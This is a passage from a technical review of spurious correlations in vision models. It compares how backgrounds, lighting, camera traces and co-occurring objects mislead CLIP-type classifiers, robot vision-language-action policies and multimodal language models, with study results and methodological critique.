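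Manual inspection of the flagged components yielded over 220 failure cases of four types. Some involved words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine. Others involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may match only part of the name. In the third type, the picture contained written text that matched the prompt, and in the fourth, a visual cue was spuriously correlated with the class.

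The measure for each type of misleading picture was how often a real picture of the class scored higher. CLIP separated real pictures from misleading ones much better when the misleading picture contained a spurious visual cue than when the problem was an ambiguous word or written text. With spurious cues, it also did better than classifiers trained with ImageNet labels on CLIP's image embeddings. More detailed prompts helped, particularly against written text.

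Backgrounds may matter more than these results indicate, because the search flags a component only if it contributes more than it does in real pictures of the class. If water contributes strongly to most pictures of water ouzels, the search will pass over an equally strong contribution in a picture of an empty stream. The method is therefore least sensitive to the most typical backgrounds. The test also included 50 spurious cues that an earlier study had found in ImageNet, which makes the comparison harder for classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. CounterAnimal has the opposite selection problem, which makes the comparison harder for CLIP-type models. Some of the worst cases are faults of the prompt, since a photograph of a construction crane is a correct match for the word "crane".

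Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. Two of its most influential components responded to red or pink skin around the lesion, which counted as evidence against melanoma. To test this cue, the researchers added red to the pictures. The share of melanomas that the classifier detected fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. These opposite changes point to a spurious correlation rather than a general loss of image quality.

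### What each kind of measure isolates

CounterAnimal uses natural photographs to measure the total drop in accuracy when animals appear in places where a model does badly. This total is useful for identifying wildlife, because an animal's appearance can also change in the wild, as when foxes change their coats with the season. For the same reason, it does not isolate the effect of the background.

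Edited pictures come closer to isolating the effect of a single factor. Erasing the background or changing the skin colour leaves the object as it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the edit. The results may still depend on how artificial the edited picture looks, and this risk is greater when a new scene is added than when the old one is removed.

Internal attribution identifies the regions or components that contribute to a score, and can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. But a large contribution to one label's score does not show that the cue decided the answer. Establishing that requires removing the cue and comparing the scores of the competing labels. For example, erasing the grass from CounterAnimal's arctic fox images would help show how much of the 41-point drop is due to the grass and how much to the foxes' summer coat.

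## Do lighting and camera matter as much as background?

In computer-rendered scenes, researchers can change one factor and keep everything else fixed, which wildlife photographs rarely allow. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, placed 3D models of objects from 54 classes in front of photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. They varied one factor at a time: the object's pose, size or position, the background, or the colour of the light. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of two CLIP models.

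| What varied | CLIP trained by OpenAI | CLIP trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard view) | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Lighting colour | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Background | 23.6% | 26.8% |
| Size | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| Pose | 16.0% | 15.9% |

Changing the background lowered the score of OpenAI's model by 6.5 percentage points, while changing the lighting colour lowered it by 1.8. The lighting change did not lower the score of the other model, which was trained on about two billion image-text pairs. Pose and size mattered more than background or lighting colour. Both models did poorly even on the standard view, perhaps because rendered objects look unlike most photographs on the web.

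Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models cope better with changes that simple pixel edits can imitate, such as a shift in colour. But they varied only the light's colour. Dim light or strong backlighting can hide more of an object's details than a coloured lamp does, so the small loss under coloured light may not extend to other kinds of lighting.

### The most damaging light

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm lighting can do when someone chooses it to cause errors. They used software to relight 300 photographs of everyday objects, searching for the lighting that made a CLIP model least confident in the correct label for each photograph. For comparison, they also relit the photographs at random. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar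 search on the same 300 photographs, but added a small patch of coloured light instead of relighting the whole scene. In both studies, the models chose among 80 labels.

| Model | Original photographs | Random relighting | Most damaging relighting | Most damaging patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
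| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four models, had the smallest drop in performance in both searches. The relit pictures also misled multimodal language models, although the search had used only CLIP-type models. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 59% with random relighting and 48% with the most damaging relighting.

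These worst cases are weak evidence about everyday lighting, because a search can find failures that almost never occur by chance. Suppose an ordinary change of light makes a model misread a certain photograph one time in 1,000. Someone who tries 1,000 independent changes has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding one that causes an error. A search that uses the results of failed attempts to choose the next change needs fewer tries. A model can therefore have low worst-case accuracy and still be reliable under normal lighting. The worst case matters mainly where someone might interfere with the lighting on purpose.

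The random relighting is closer to ordinary variation, but it probably overstates the effect of lighting. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The originals scored 3.65, the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and the most damaging ones between 2.11 and 2.17. Even random relighting evidently made the pictures look less natural, so artefacts from the software may account for some of the 5 to 26 points that the models lost. Neither study changed the backgrounds of the same photographs, so the losses can't be used to rank lighting against background.

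### When lighting predicts the class

All these tests treat lighting as a disturbance. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that lighting can do much more harm when it predicted the class in training.

Researchers trained CLIP's image encoder further on rendered objects. When every training picture had the standard lighting, changing the light's colour lowered accuracy on new objects by 2.0 points, and changing the background lowered it by 16.7. In another version, they varied the lighting colour for half the classes during training and kept it fixed for the other half. This produced a 53-point gap between the two halves at test time, and the same experiment with backgrounds produced a 54-point gap.

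Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a failure to carry robustness over from one class to another, but a spurious correlation is a more specific explanation and probably the right one. In that training set, unusual light appears with only 27 of the 54 classes, so it rules out the other 27. In the earlier causal model, p(z | y) is zero for those classes, and no evidence from the object's shape can outweigh a factor of zero. Lack of exposure to coloured light can't explain the gap, because the model given no coloured light in this training lost only 2 points.

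Lighting colour did about as much harm as background when it predicted the class equally well, and far less when it didn't. The effect of lighting on a CLIP-type model therefore depends on how closely lighting is associated with objects in web data.

### Traces of the camera

Many image files record the camera's settings, so researchers can measure whether those settings correlate with what a picture shows. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 40 million images with such records from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. It sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied with the topic. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land, and exposure times differed between the bird and kitchen topics. Exposure time depends partly on the available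 light, so lighting probably also correlates with what a picture shows.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether image encoders retain traces of how a picture was taken or processed. They compared encoders trained on image-text pairs (CLIP, SigLIP and a third), on class labels (ViT and ConvNeXt) and on images alone (DINO and DINOv2). They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict the camera or the processing from the embedding. The encoders trained on image-text pairs and the label-trained ConvNeXt were the most sensitive to these traces.

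To test for traces of processing, the researchers compressed or resized ImageNet photographs at random. A photograph's content was therefore unrelated to its compression, so a classifier that guesses the compression correctly must be using traces the compression left in the image. Guessing the camera from ordinary photographs is weaker evidence, because someone could predict a long lens from seeing a footballer, just as they could predict dim light from seeing an owl in the earlier example.

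A trace may be present in an embedding without affecting the predicted class. To test whether it has an effect, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test picture by its most similar labelled examples in two setups. In the favourable setup, examples of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture and all other examples had a different one. In the unfavourable setup, only the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression. An encoder that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both.

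For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the arrangements. The difference was 4.2 points with resizing instead, and 3.5 points in a similar retrieval test with smartphones and digital cameras. These effects are small, given that the unfavourable arrangement puts every correct example at a disadvantage. Compression and camera type would matter less in an ordinary collection, where examples of every class come from a mixture of sources. CLIP-type models may be affected more than this ResNet-50, because they were among the most sensitive encoders.

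### Why encoders keep what captions leave out

Captions rarely mention compression or exposure time. The identifiability theorem discussed earlier predicts that contrastive training discards factors that affect only the image, but the theorem assumes that these factors are independent of the content. The associations in Re-LAION-2B violate that assumption.

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether such associations cause the sensitivity. They recompressed ImageNet to give each class a typical compression setting, and varied the share of pictures that followed this pattern. When compression was independent of class, the linear classifier could barely predict the setting from the trained network's embeddings. As the association grew stronger, the classifier predicted the setting better, and the network became less accurate on the original test pictures. The classifier also got better at predicting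 resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not linked either to the classes. The network had apparently learned to respond to fine pixel traces in general.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with a stronger, natural or weaker association between topic and camera settings. Camera type consistently affected the models trained with the stronger association most, and it tended to affect those trained with the weaker one least. The settings did not become consistently easier to predict from the embeddings. Even so, the results show that training does not necessarily remove a factor's influence just because captions don't mention it. It matters at least as much whether the factor predicts something that captions do mention.

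The researchers tried two ways of reducing the sensitivity. One was to randomly change the colours of training pictures, blur them or turn them grey, which hides many of the traces. The other was to add a single linear layer to a finished encoder. They trained a classifier to predict the compression from the layer's output, then trained the layer to make those predictions uninformative while keeping its output close to the original embedding. They repeated these two steps ten times. The table gives results for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

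| Treatment | Accuracy in guessing compression (chance is about 17%) | Effect of compression on recognition | Effect of camera type on retrieval | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 78.2% |
| Edited training pictures | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points | 76.5% |

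The added layer also reduced the sensitivity of released CLIP and SigLIP models without lowering their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Although it was trained only on changes in compression, it weakened other traces too.

DINOv2 was less sensitive than the CLIP-type models. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to its training, which uses neither labels nor captions. But that training also includes random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale, which on their own reduced ResNet-50's sensitivity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

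### Robot policies

A robot policy computes a robot's next movements from camera images. Many recent policies, called vision-language-action models, start from a vision-language model and learn from recorded demonstrations, so they can also take written instructions. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a named grocery item. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks to find out which changes make the policies fail.

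The benchmark has 10,030 tasks and varies seven factors: lighting, background, camera viewpoint, image noise, the arrangement of objects, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Lighting variations alter the light's colour or direction, the strength of highlights, or whether objects cast shadows. Background variations replace the textures of the room or the work surface. Viewpoint variations move or turn the fixed camera that films the robot from outside.

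Fei and colleagues tested ten existing policies on LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates for five of them.

| Policy | Original tasks | Changed lighting | Changed background | Changed viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 56.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 10.4% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 13.8% |
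| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 43.7% | 17.1% | 0.1% |

OpenVLA almost always failed under changed lighting, while OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different fine-tuning method, lost only 8.4 points. Six of the ten policies did worse with changed lighting than with changed backgrounds, three did worse with changed backgrounds, and one did equally well with both. Lighting may be harder for many policies because it changes how the object and the robot arm look, whereas a new wall texture does not.

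All ten policies did worse with a changed viewpoint than with either of the other changes. However, moving a camera by 40 degrees and turning a lamp red can't be compared on a common scale. Moving the camera also makes the task harder, because the policy has to work out where an object is from an unfamiliar angle. The low scores alone are therefore not evidence of a spurious correlation.

Fei and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to lighting changes to a camera on the robot's wrist, which OpenVLA lacks. When they replaced the outside camera's picture with a black one, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, so the wrist camera clearly provides useful information. But without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 76.8% of the tasks with changed lighting, only 12 points less than with one and 69 points more than OpenVLA. Most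 of its lead over OpenVLA must therefore come from other differences between the policies. The wrist camera made a much bigger difference in the viewpoint tests, where its own picture stayed the same.

The policies also used the scene to identify the task. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. In the training demonstrations, the layout of the scene had been enough to predict the right movement, so the policies could rely on a spurious correlation with the whole scene instead of on the instruction.

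Training on more varied scenes helped. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 demonstrations with the same kinds of changes and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed viewpoints, from 92.7% to 94.9% with changed lighting and from 91.0% to 93.9% with changed backgrounds. The training scenes and the tests were produced by the same kind of automated process, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of changes.

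Across all seven factors, this retrained policy succeeded in 79.5% of the tasks, and the standard OpenVLA-OFT in 69.6%. *StellaVLA* (2026), a report by StellarEdge AI on its own policy, gives an overall success rate of 85.1%. That policy has a wrist camera and receives a demonstration of the same task, broken down into written steps and movements. The overall rate also covers changes to the instruction and the robot's starting position, so it does not show that the policy handles lighting or background better than OpenVLA-OFT, which already had little room to improve on those two factors.

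### Predicting a domain-invariant future

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy can follow the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. During training, one group of LIBERO tasks appeared only from the left and another only from the right, and the test swapped the viewpoints. An ordinary policy never completed the requested task. It scored 0.73 for carrying out tasks from the group usually paired with that viewpoint, on a scale where 0 means it never made this substitution. The viewpoint therefore acted as a spurious cue, as well as making the tasks harder.

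Their remedy, called DILL, trains the policy to predict what will happen next in the task while leaving out how the scene looks. It works as follows:

1. The researchers make several versions of short video clips of robots at work, with different viewpoints, surroundings, camera properties or image quality.
2. A task encoder learns to give similar vectors to different versions of the same clip. A domain encoder learns to give similar vectors to different clips with the same visual conditions. A penalty discourages any correlation between the two kinds of vector.
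3. From the current image and the instruction, the policy learns to predict the task encoder's vector for the next few frames. A further penalty discourages its own representation of the current image from correlating with the domain encoder's vector.
4. The policy computes its movements from the predicted vector and its representation of the current image.

The two encoders are needed only for training. In the test with swapped viewpoints, DILL completed 58% of the requested tasks and lowered the substitution score to 0.05. Predicting the future was not enough by itself. A policy that predicted vectors from an ordinary video encoder, which mix the task with the visual conditions, still completed none of the tasks and had a substitution score of 0.65.

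Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus. The table compares it with two other policies that don't use wrist cameras. The control has the same basic design as DILL and was trained on the same altered clips, but only to copy the demonstrated movements.

| Policy | Original tasks | Viewpoint | Image noise | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 10.4% | 49.9% | 76.8% | 93.6% |
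| Control | 82.0% | 39.3% | 6.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |

DILL did better than the control on all four kinds of change, so its advantage does not come simply from training on more varied pictures. It did better than OpenVLA-OFT with changed viewpoints and noise but had lower success rates with changed lighting and backgrounds, partly because it was weaker on the original tasks. Changed lighting lowered DILL's success rate by 12.2 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 18.5, whereas changed backgrounds lowered DILL's by 11.6 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 1.7. OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice on these figures for a robot whose camera stays in place while its surroundings change.

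On a real robot, Kim and colleagues linked the target object's colour to the viewpoint during training, then reversed the pairing. The ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and DILL in 80.2%. A version of DILL that learned to match the task vector for the present instead of the future reached 83.3%, so removing the visual conditions seems to matter more here than looking ahead. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter that the encoders had not been trained on, DILL succeeded in 82.0% of trials and the version that matched the present in 77.2%. That difference is about as large as the reported margins of 4 to 5 points on each figure.

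## Do multimodal language models make the same errors?

Unlike a zero-shot classifier, a multimodal language model can answer that an object isn't in the picture, so surroundings can mislead it in two ways. It may miss an object that lacks its usual surroundings, or report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. Researchers call the second error object hallucination.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, found that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.2 made both errors with fire hydrants. It recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places, such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one about seven times as often when the picture showed a street as when it didn't.

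### Missed objects and imagined ones

Hosseini and colleagues developed a procedure called SpurLens to find such cues for many kinds of object:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear in pictures of the target object, such as a pavement for a hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 weed out parts of the object and things that almost always accompany it.
2. An object detector searches every picture for each cue. The picture's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is there.
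3. For each cue, the procedure takes the pictures with the highest scores and those with the lowest, 50 or 100 of each.
4. The model under test answers three yes/no questions about whether the target is in each picture. The gap for a cue is the share of "yes" answers in the high-scoring pictures minus the share in the low-scoring ones.
5. The cue with the largest gap counts as the strongest spurious cue for that object.

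In pictures that contain the target, a gap means the model misses more objects without the cue, and in pictures that don't, it means the cue causes hallucinations. The researchers used the dataset's labels to determine whether the target was present, since a detector might rely on the same cues as the model. They also checked the detector's results by hand and discarded cues that it had identified badly.

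The table gives averages over 100 ImageNet classes and over the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In each cell, the first figure is for pictures with the strongest cue and the second for pictures without it. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | Present objects recognised, ImageNet | Present objects recognised, COCO | Absent objects reported, ImageNet | Absent objects reported, COCO |
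|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.3% → 92.4% | 94.5% → 81.5% | 11.1% → 0.6% | 11.7% → 1.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.5% → 73.8% | 94.8% → 82.0% | 8.3% → 0.6% | 16.1% → 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.2% → 78.3% | 95.3% → 81.5% | 18.8% → 1.4% | 20.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.9% → 83.6% | 87.6% → 69.7% | 4.6% → 0.3% | 9.8% → 1.1% |

Hosseini and colleagues say that spurious cues increase hallucination more than tenfold. On ImageNet, hallucination rates are 13 to 19 times as high with the cue, but on COCO they are only 5 to 9 times as high. These ratios are large partly because the models rarely hallucinated without the cue. The absolute increase was 4 to 18 percentage points.

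Choosing the cue with the largest gap inflates the results, much as choosing backgrounds by accuracy did in CounterAnimal. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of pictures and none of 32 cues has any effect. With 50 pictures at each end of the ranking, the largest gap would still be about 12 points by chance. SpurLens consistently found larger gaps than the best of several random rankings, so the cues do matter, but the recognition gaps in the table are probably too large.

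Chance explains much less of the hallucination. If Qwen2-VL reported an absent object in 0.6% of pictures regardless of the cue, the worst of 32 random sets of 50 pictures would usually contain one or two errors (2–4%), well below the 11.1% in the table.

Models report absent objects much more often in pictures designed to provoke this error. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original model did so in 56–65% of such pictures, and further training reduced this to 12–23%.

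### Changing the question

Hosseini and colleagues also tested three changes to the prompt: taking a majority vote over several wordings of the question, having the model describe the picture before answering, and telling the model to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.6.

| Prompt | Present objects recognised, with cue | Present objects recognised, without cue | Absent objects reported, with cue | Absent objects reported, without cue |
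|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 91.4% | 85.2% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Majority vote | 92.4% | 86.4% | 11.0% | 1.9% |
| Description first | 89.3% | 72.0% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Warning about background | 99.2% | 91.2% | 24.6% | 5.8% |

The description and the warning mainly changed how readily LLaVA answered "yes". Describing the picture first more than halved its hallucinations, but LLaVA then missed 28% of the objects without their usual cue, up from 15%. Warning it to ignore the background made it miss fewer objects but hallucinate more. The warning also increased hallucination in Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 when the cue was present. The majority vote slightly reduced both errors in all three models, but a gap remained with every prompt.

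### Background and lighting in MM-SpuBench

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) allows a rough comparison of background and lighting cues. It has 2,400 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of cue: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, viewing angle, and shape. The pictures come from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, and from four difficult variants of ImageNet.

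The researchers selected pictures that a CLIP model misclassified but whose correct class was among its next few guesses. GPT-4V assigned each picture one or two kinds of cue and wrote a question with four possible answers. For a picture of a boot in a bathroom, the question was what is standing next to the hygiene products. A model chose "a container for liquids", which would have fitted the mouthwash.

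The table gives results for six of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Released | Background | Lighting and shadows | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | 83.6% | 84.9% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 80.6% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 60.1% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 2024 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 74.7% |
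| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2023 | 34.2% | 45.3% | 33.7% |

Of the 16 models in the full results, 12 did better on lighting than on background. However, the percentages imply that there were only about 53 lighting questions, so one answer changes a lighting score by almost 2 points. GPT-4o's lead of 2.4 points on lighting is little more than one question. Relative size was clearly harder for GPT-4o, which scored 60.9% on it.

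The benchmark has no matching pictures without the cues, so a low score may just mean that the questions are difficult. GPT-4V also helped write the questions, which may partly explain why it ranked first.

In a further test, the researchers told the models which kind of cue was involved and let them reason before answering. This raised Claude 3 Opus's score to 81.7% and GPT-4V's to 83.2%, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 47.9%.

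### Starting from a model's errors

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

To test each case, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. An image generator then drew ten pictures of each scene. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 patterns, each with the original picture and ten synthetic pictures that contain the cue. In one pattern, a person is walking with ski poles and the model answers that the person is skiing.

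With only ten pictures per scene, some cases will have passed by luck. If three models were each right half the time with or without the cue, at least one would still show a 30-point gap about a third of the time. Some patterns, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person, also have little to do with surroundings.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 to 2025 and compared their scores with those on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows eight of the models. Guessing would score 40.7%.

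| Model | Released | Original pictures with cue | Synthetic pictures with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2024 | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2025 | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
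| o4-mini | 2025 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 2025 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures, which suggests that something in the pictures drew them towards a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o's score is very low mostly because the questions were selected from those it had already answered wrongly. The other models' scores are more informative, though questions that mislead GPT-4o may be hard for other reasons too. The ordinary questions show different scenes, so the gaps of 40 to 65 points between scores on them and on the original pictures probably overstate the effect of the cues.

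Prompting the models to list possible spurious features, and then answer without relying on them, worked better here than the warning in Hosseini and colleagues' test. On the original pictures, it raised accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama 3.2 11B, and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right, since about half the answers were still wrong, but the prompt did help, and it changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 2 points.

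### Training on synthetic examples

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to resist cues it had not seen in training. They trained two models further on about 80% of the patterns and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

| Further training | Original pictures, new patterns | Synthetic pictures, new patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
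| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with cue | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic pictures more than doubled accuracy on the original pictures of new patterns, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy also rose on the original pictures, from 41.6% to 80.0%, and fell on ordinary questions, from 73.4% to 56.8%. The synthetic set was ten times as large as the set of original pictures, which may explain much of its advantage.

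Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and had previously relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. A simpler possibility is that the models may have learned to reject whichever answer the most prominent cue suggested, since the cue pointed to a wrong answer in every synthetic training picture. That rule would carry over to new patterns but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced both the gain and the loss, which fits either explanation. A better test would use new pictures in which the same cue sometimes points to the right answer.

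### Replacing one object in a photograph

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, edited photographs so that they could compare a model's answers about nearly the same scene. Their causal graph contains the image X, the question Q, the model's answer Y and the associations between objects in the training data, C:

X → Y, Q → Y, C → X, C → Y

Here Y is the model's answer, whereas in the earlier graph it was the true class. The arrow from C to Y represents what the model has learned about which objects appear together. If C affects both the image and the answer, a model may report skis because the image shows a person on a snowy slope, without relying on the skis.

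To measure this, Xu and colleagues replace one object with another that rarely appears in such a scene. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of the replacement is

effect = E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

where x′ is the edited image and "do" means that the researchers set the image themselves. The formula compares accuracy before and after the edit. It isolates the effect of the association only if the edit changes nothing else that matters.

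In one photograph, a person with a backpack is skiing. Gemini chose a bear as the replacement, and an image generator drew it in the person's place. Xu and colleagues then asked three kinds of question:

- Does the model still recognise the skis? A fall in accuracy suggests that it had relied on the person.
- Does the model report a snowboard, which is absent from both pictures? If it makes this mistake less often after the edit, the person had encouraged the hallucination.
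- Does the model recognise the bear?

The benchmark has 757 photographs from COCO, 1,387 edited versions and 9,709 questions. Xu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, six of which appear in the table.

| Model | Context objects recognised, before → after | Correct "no" for absent objects, before → after | Inserted objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 90.9% → 86.4% | 81.1% → 82.2% | 6.8% |
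| Kimi-VL | 91.0% → 85.6% | 75.2% → 85.4% | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 88.9% → 86.1% | 72.4% → 79.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.0% → 68.2% | 97.6% → 98.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 75.5% | 91.0% → 92.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% → 73.8% | 87.4% → 87.7% | 21.4% |

Across the nine models, recognition of the context object fell by 1.8 to 8.1 points. Editing damage may explain some of this drop, because the image generator redrew an area slightly larger than the original object, which could include part of the skis. Once the usual companion was gone, false reports fell by 10 points for Kimi-VL and 7 for InternVL2.5, but by no more than 1.5 points for six of the nine models. Artefacts are a less likely reason for this second result, because accuracy improved after the edit.

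The third measure is weaker because it doesn't compare the inserted object with the same object in a familiar scene. Qwen2.5-VL missed 27.3% of inserted objects, but it also missed 30% of the context objects in the untouched photographs, so it evidently tends to answer "no" more than the other models do. Six of the nine models missed inserted objects less often than they missed context objects.

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL as an example. The two before-and-after comparisons suggest the opposite for this model. Its recognition of context objects fell less than any other model's, and its false reports hardly changed.

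### Where the error arises

A multimodal language model could go wrong in its image encoder or later, when the language model forms an answer. Hosseini and colleagues tested the encoder by training a simple classifier on its vectors, without any language model. The classifier was about 6 points less accurate on pictures with the weakest cues than on those with the strongest, a gap similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same dataset. They conclude that the encoder is largely responsible. But the classifier itself could have learned to depend on the cues if they usually accompanied the objects in its labelled training photographs.

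They also removed the image patches that showed the object before the encoder processed them. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 34–39% of pictures with a strong cue and in 15–17% of those without one. But the missing patches roughly trace the object's outline, which may have revealed what it was. On completely black pictures, LLaVA-1.6 never answered "yes", but Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 did 4–7% of the time, which a visual cue can't explain.

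*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background, and gives examples in which they seem to infer the colour from the surrounding regions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested whether visual evidence disappears before the model answers. They used pictures of animals with an unusual number of legs, which three models almost always miscounted. They took only the vectors at the image-patch positions in each model's last layer and used an image generator to redraw the picture from them. The generator had learned only from ordinary pictures, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg by itself.

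Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The pictures showed the unusual number in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL (2025), and in 97.8% for both Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 (2026). The evidence was therefore still present in the last layer, but the models had not used it in their answers. It may have been in a form they could not easily use, since a separate trained network had to convert the vectors for the image generator.

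In another experiment, Li and colleagues used pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked each model to name the surroundings twice, first using only the image and then ignoring it. A model passed if it ranked "desert" above "cityscape" the first time and reversed the order the second time. Six models passed an average of 14.7% of such pairs, across questions about place and time, colour, size, number and weight. Random ranking would score 25%, but a model that gives the same answer both times always fails.

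The models did much better, scoring 43.4%, when a sentence stated the same facts in place of the picture. Almost all of the difference came from questions where they had to follow the evidence, which they did 73.9% of the time with a sentence but 45.7% with a picture. When they had to ignore the evidence, they succeeded about 69% of the time with either.

Li and colleagues also influenced this choice inside the model by learning a single direction in its internal vectors and setting the value along it to favour either the image or prior knowledge. This raised the average to 37.7% without any instruction in the prompt, compared with 5.9% for a random direction. Further training on the place-and-time questions raised the average to 52.7%, but questions about weight hardly improved.

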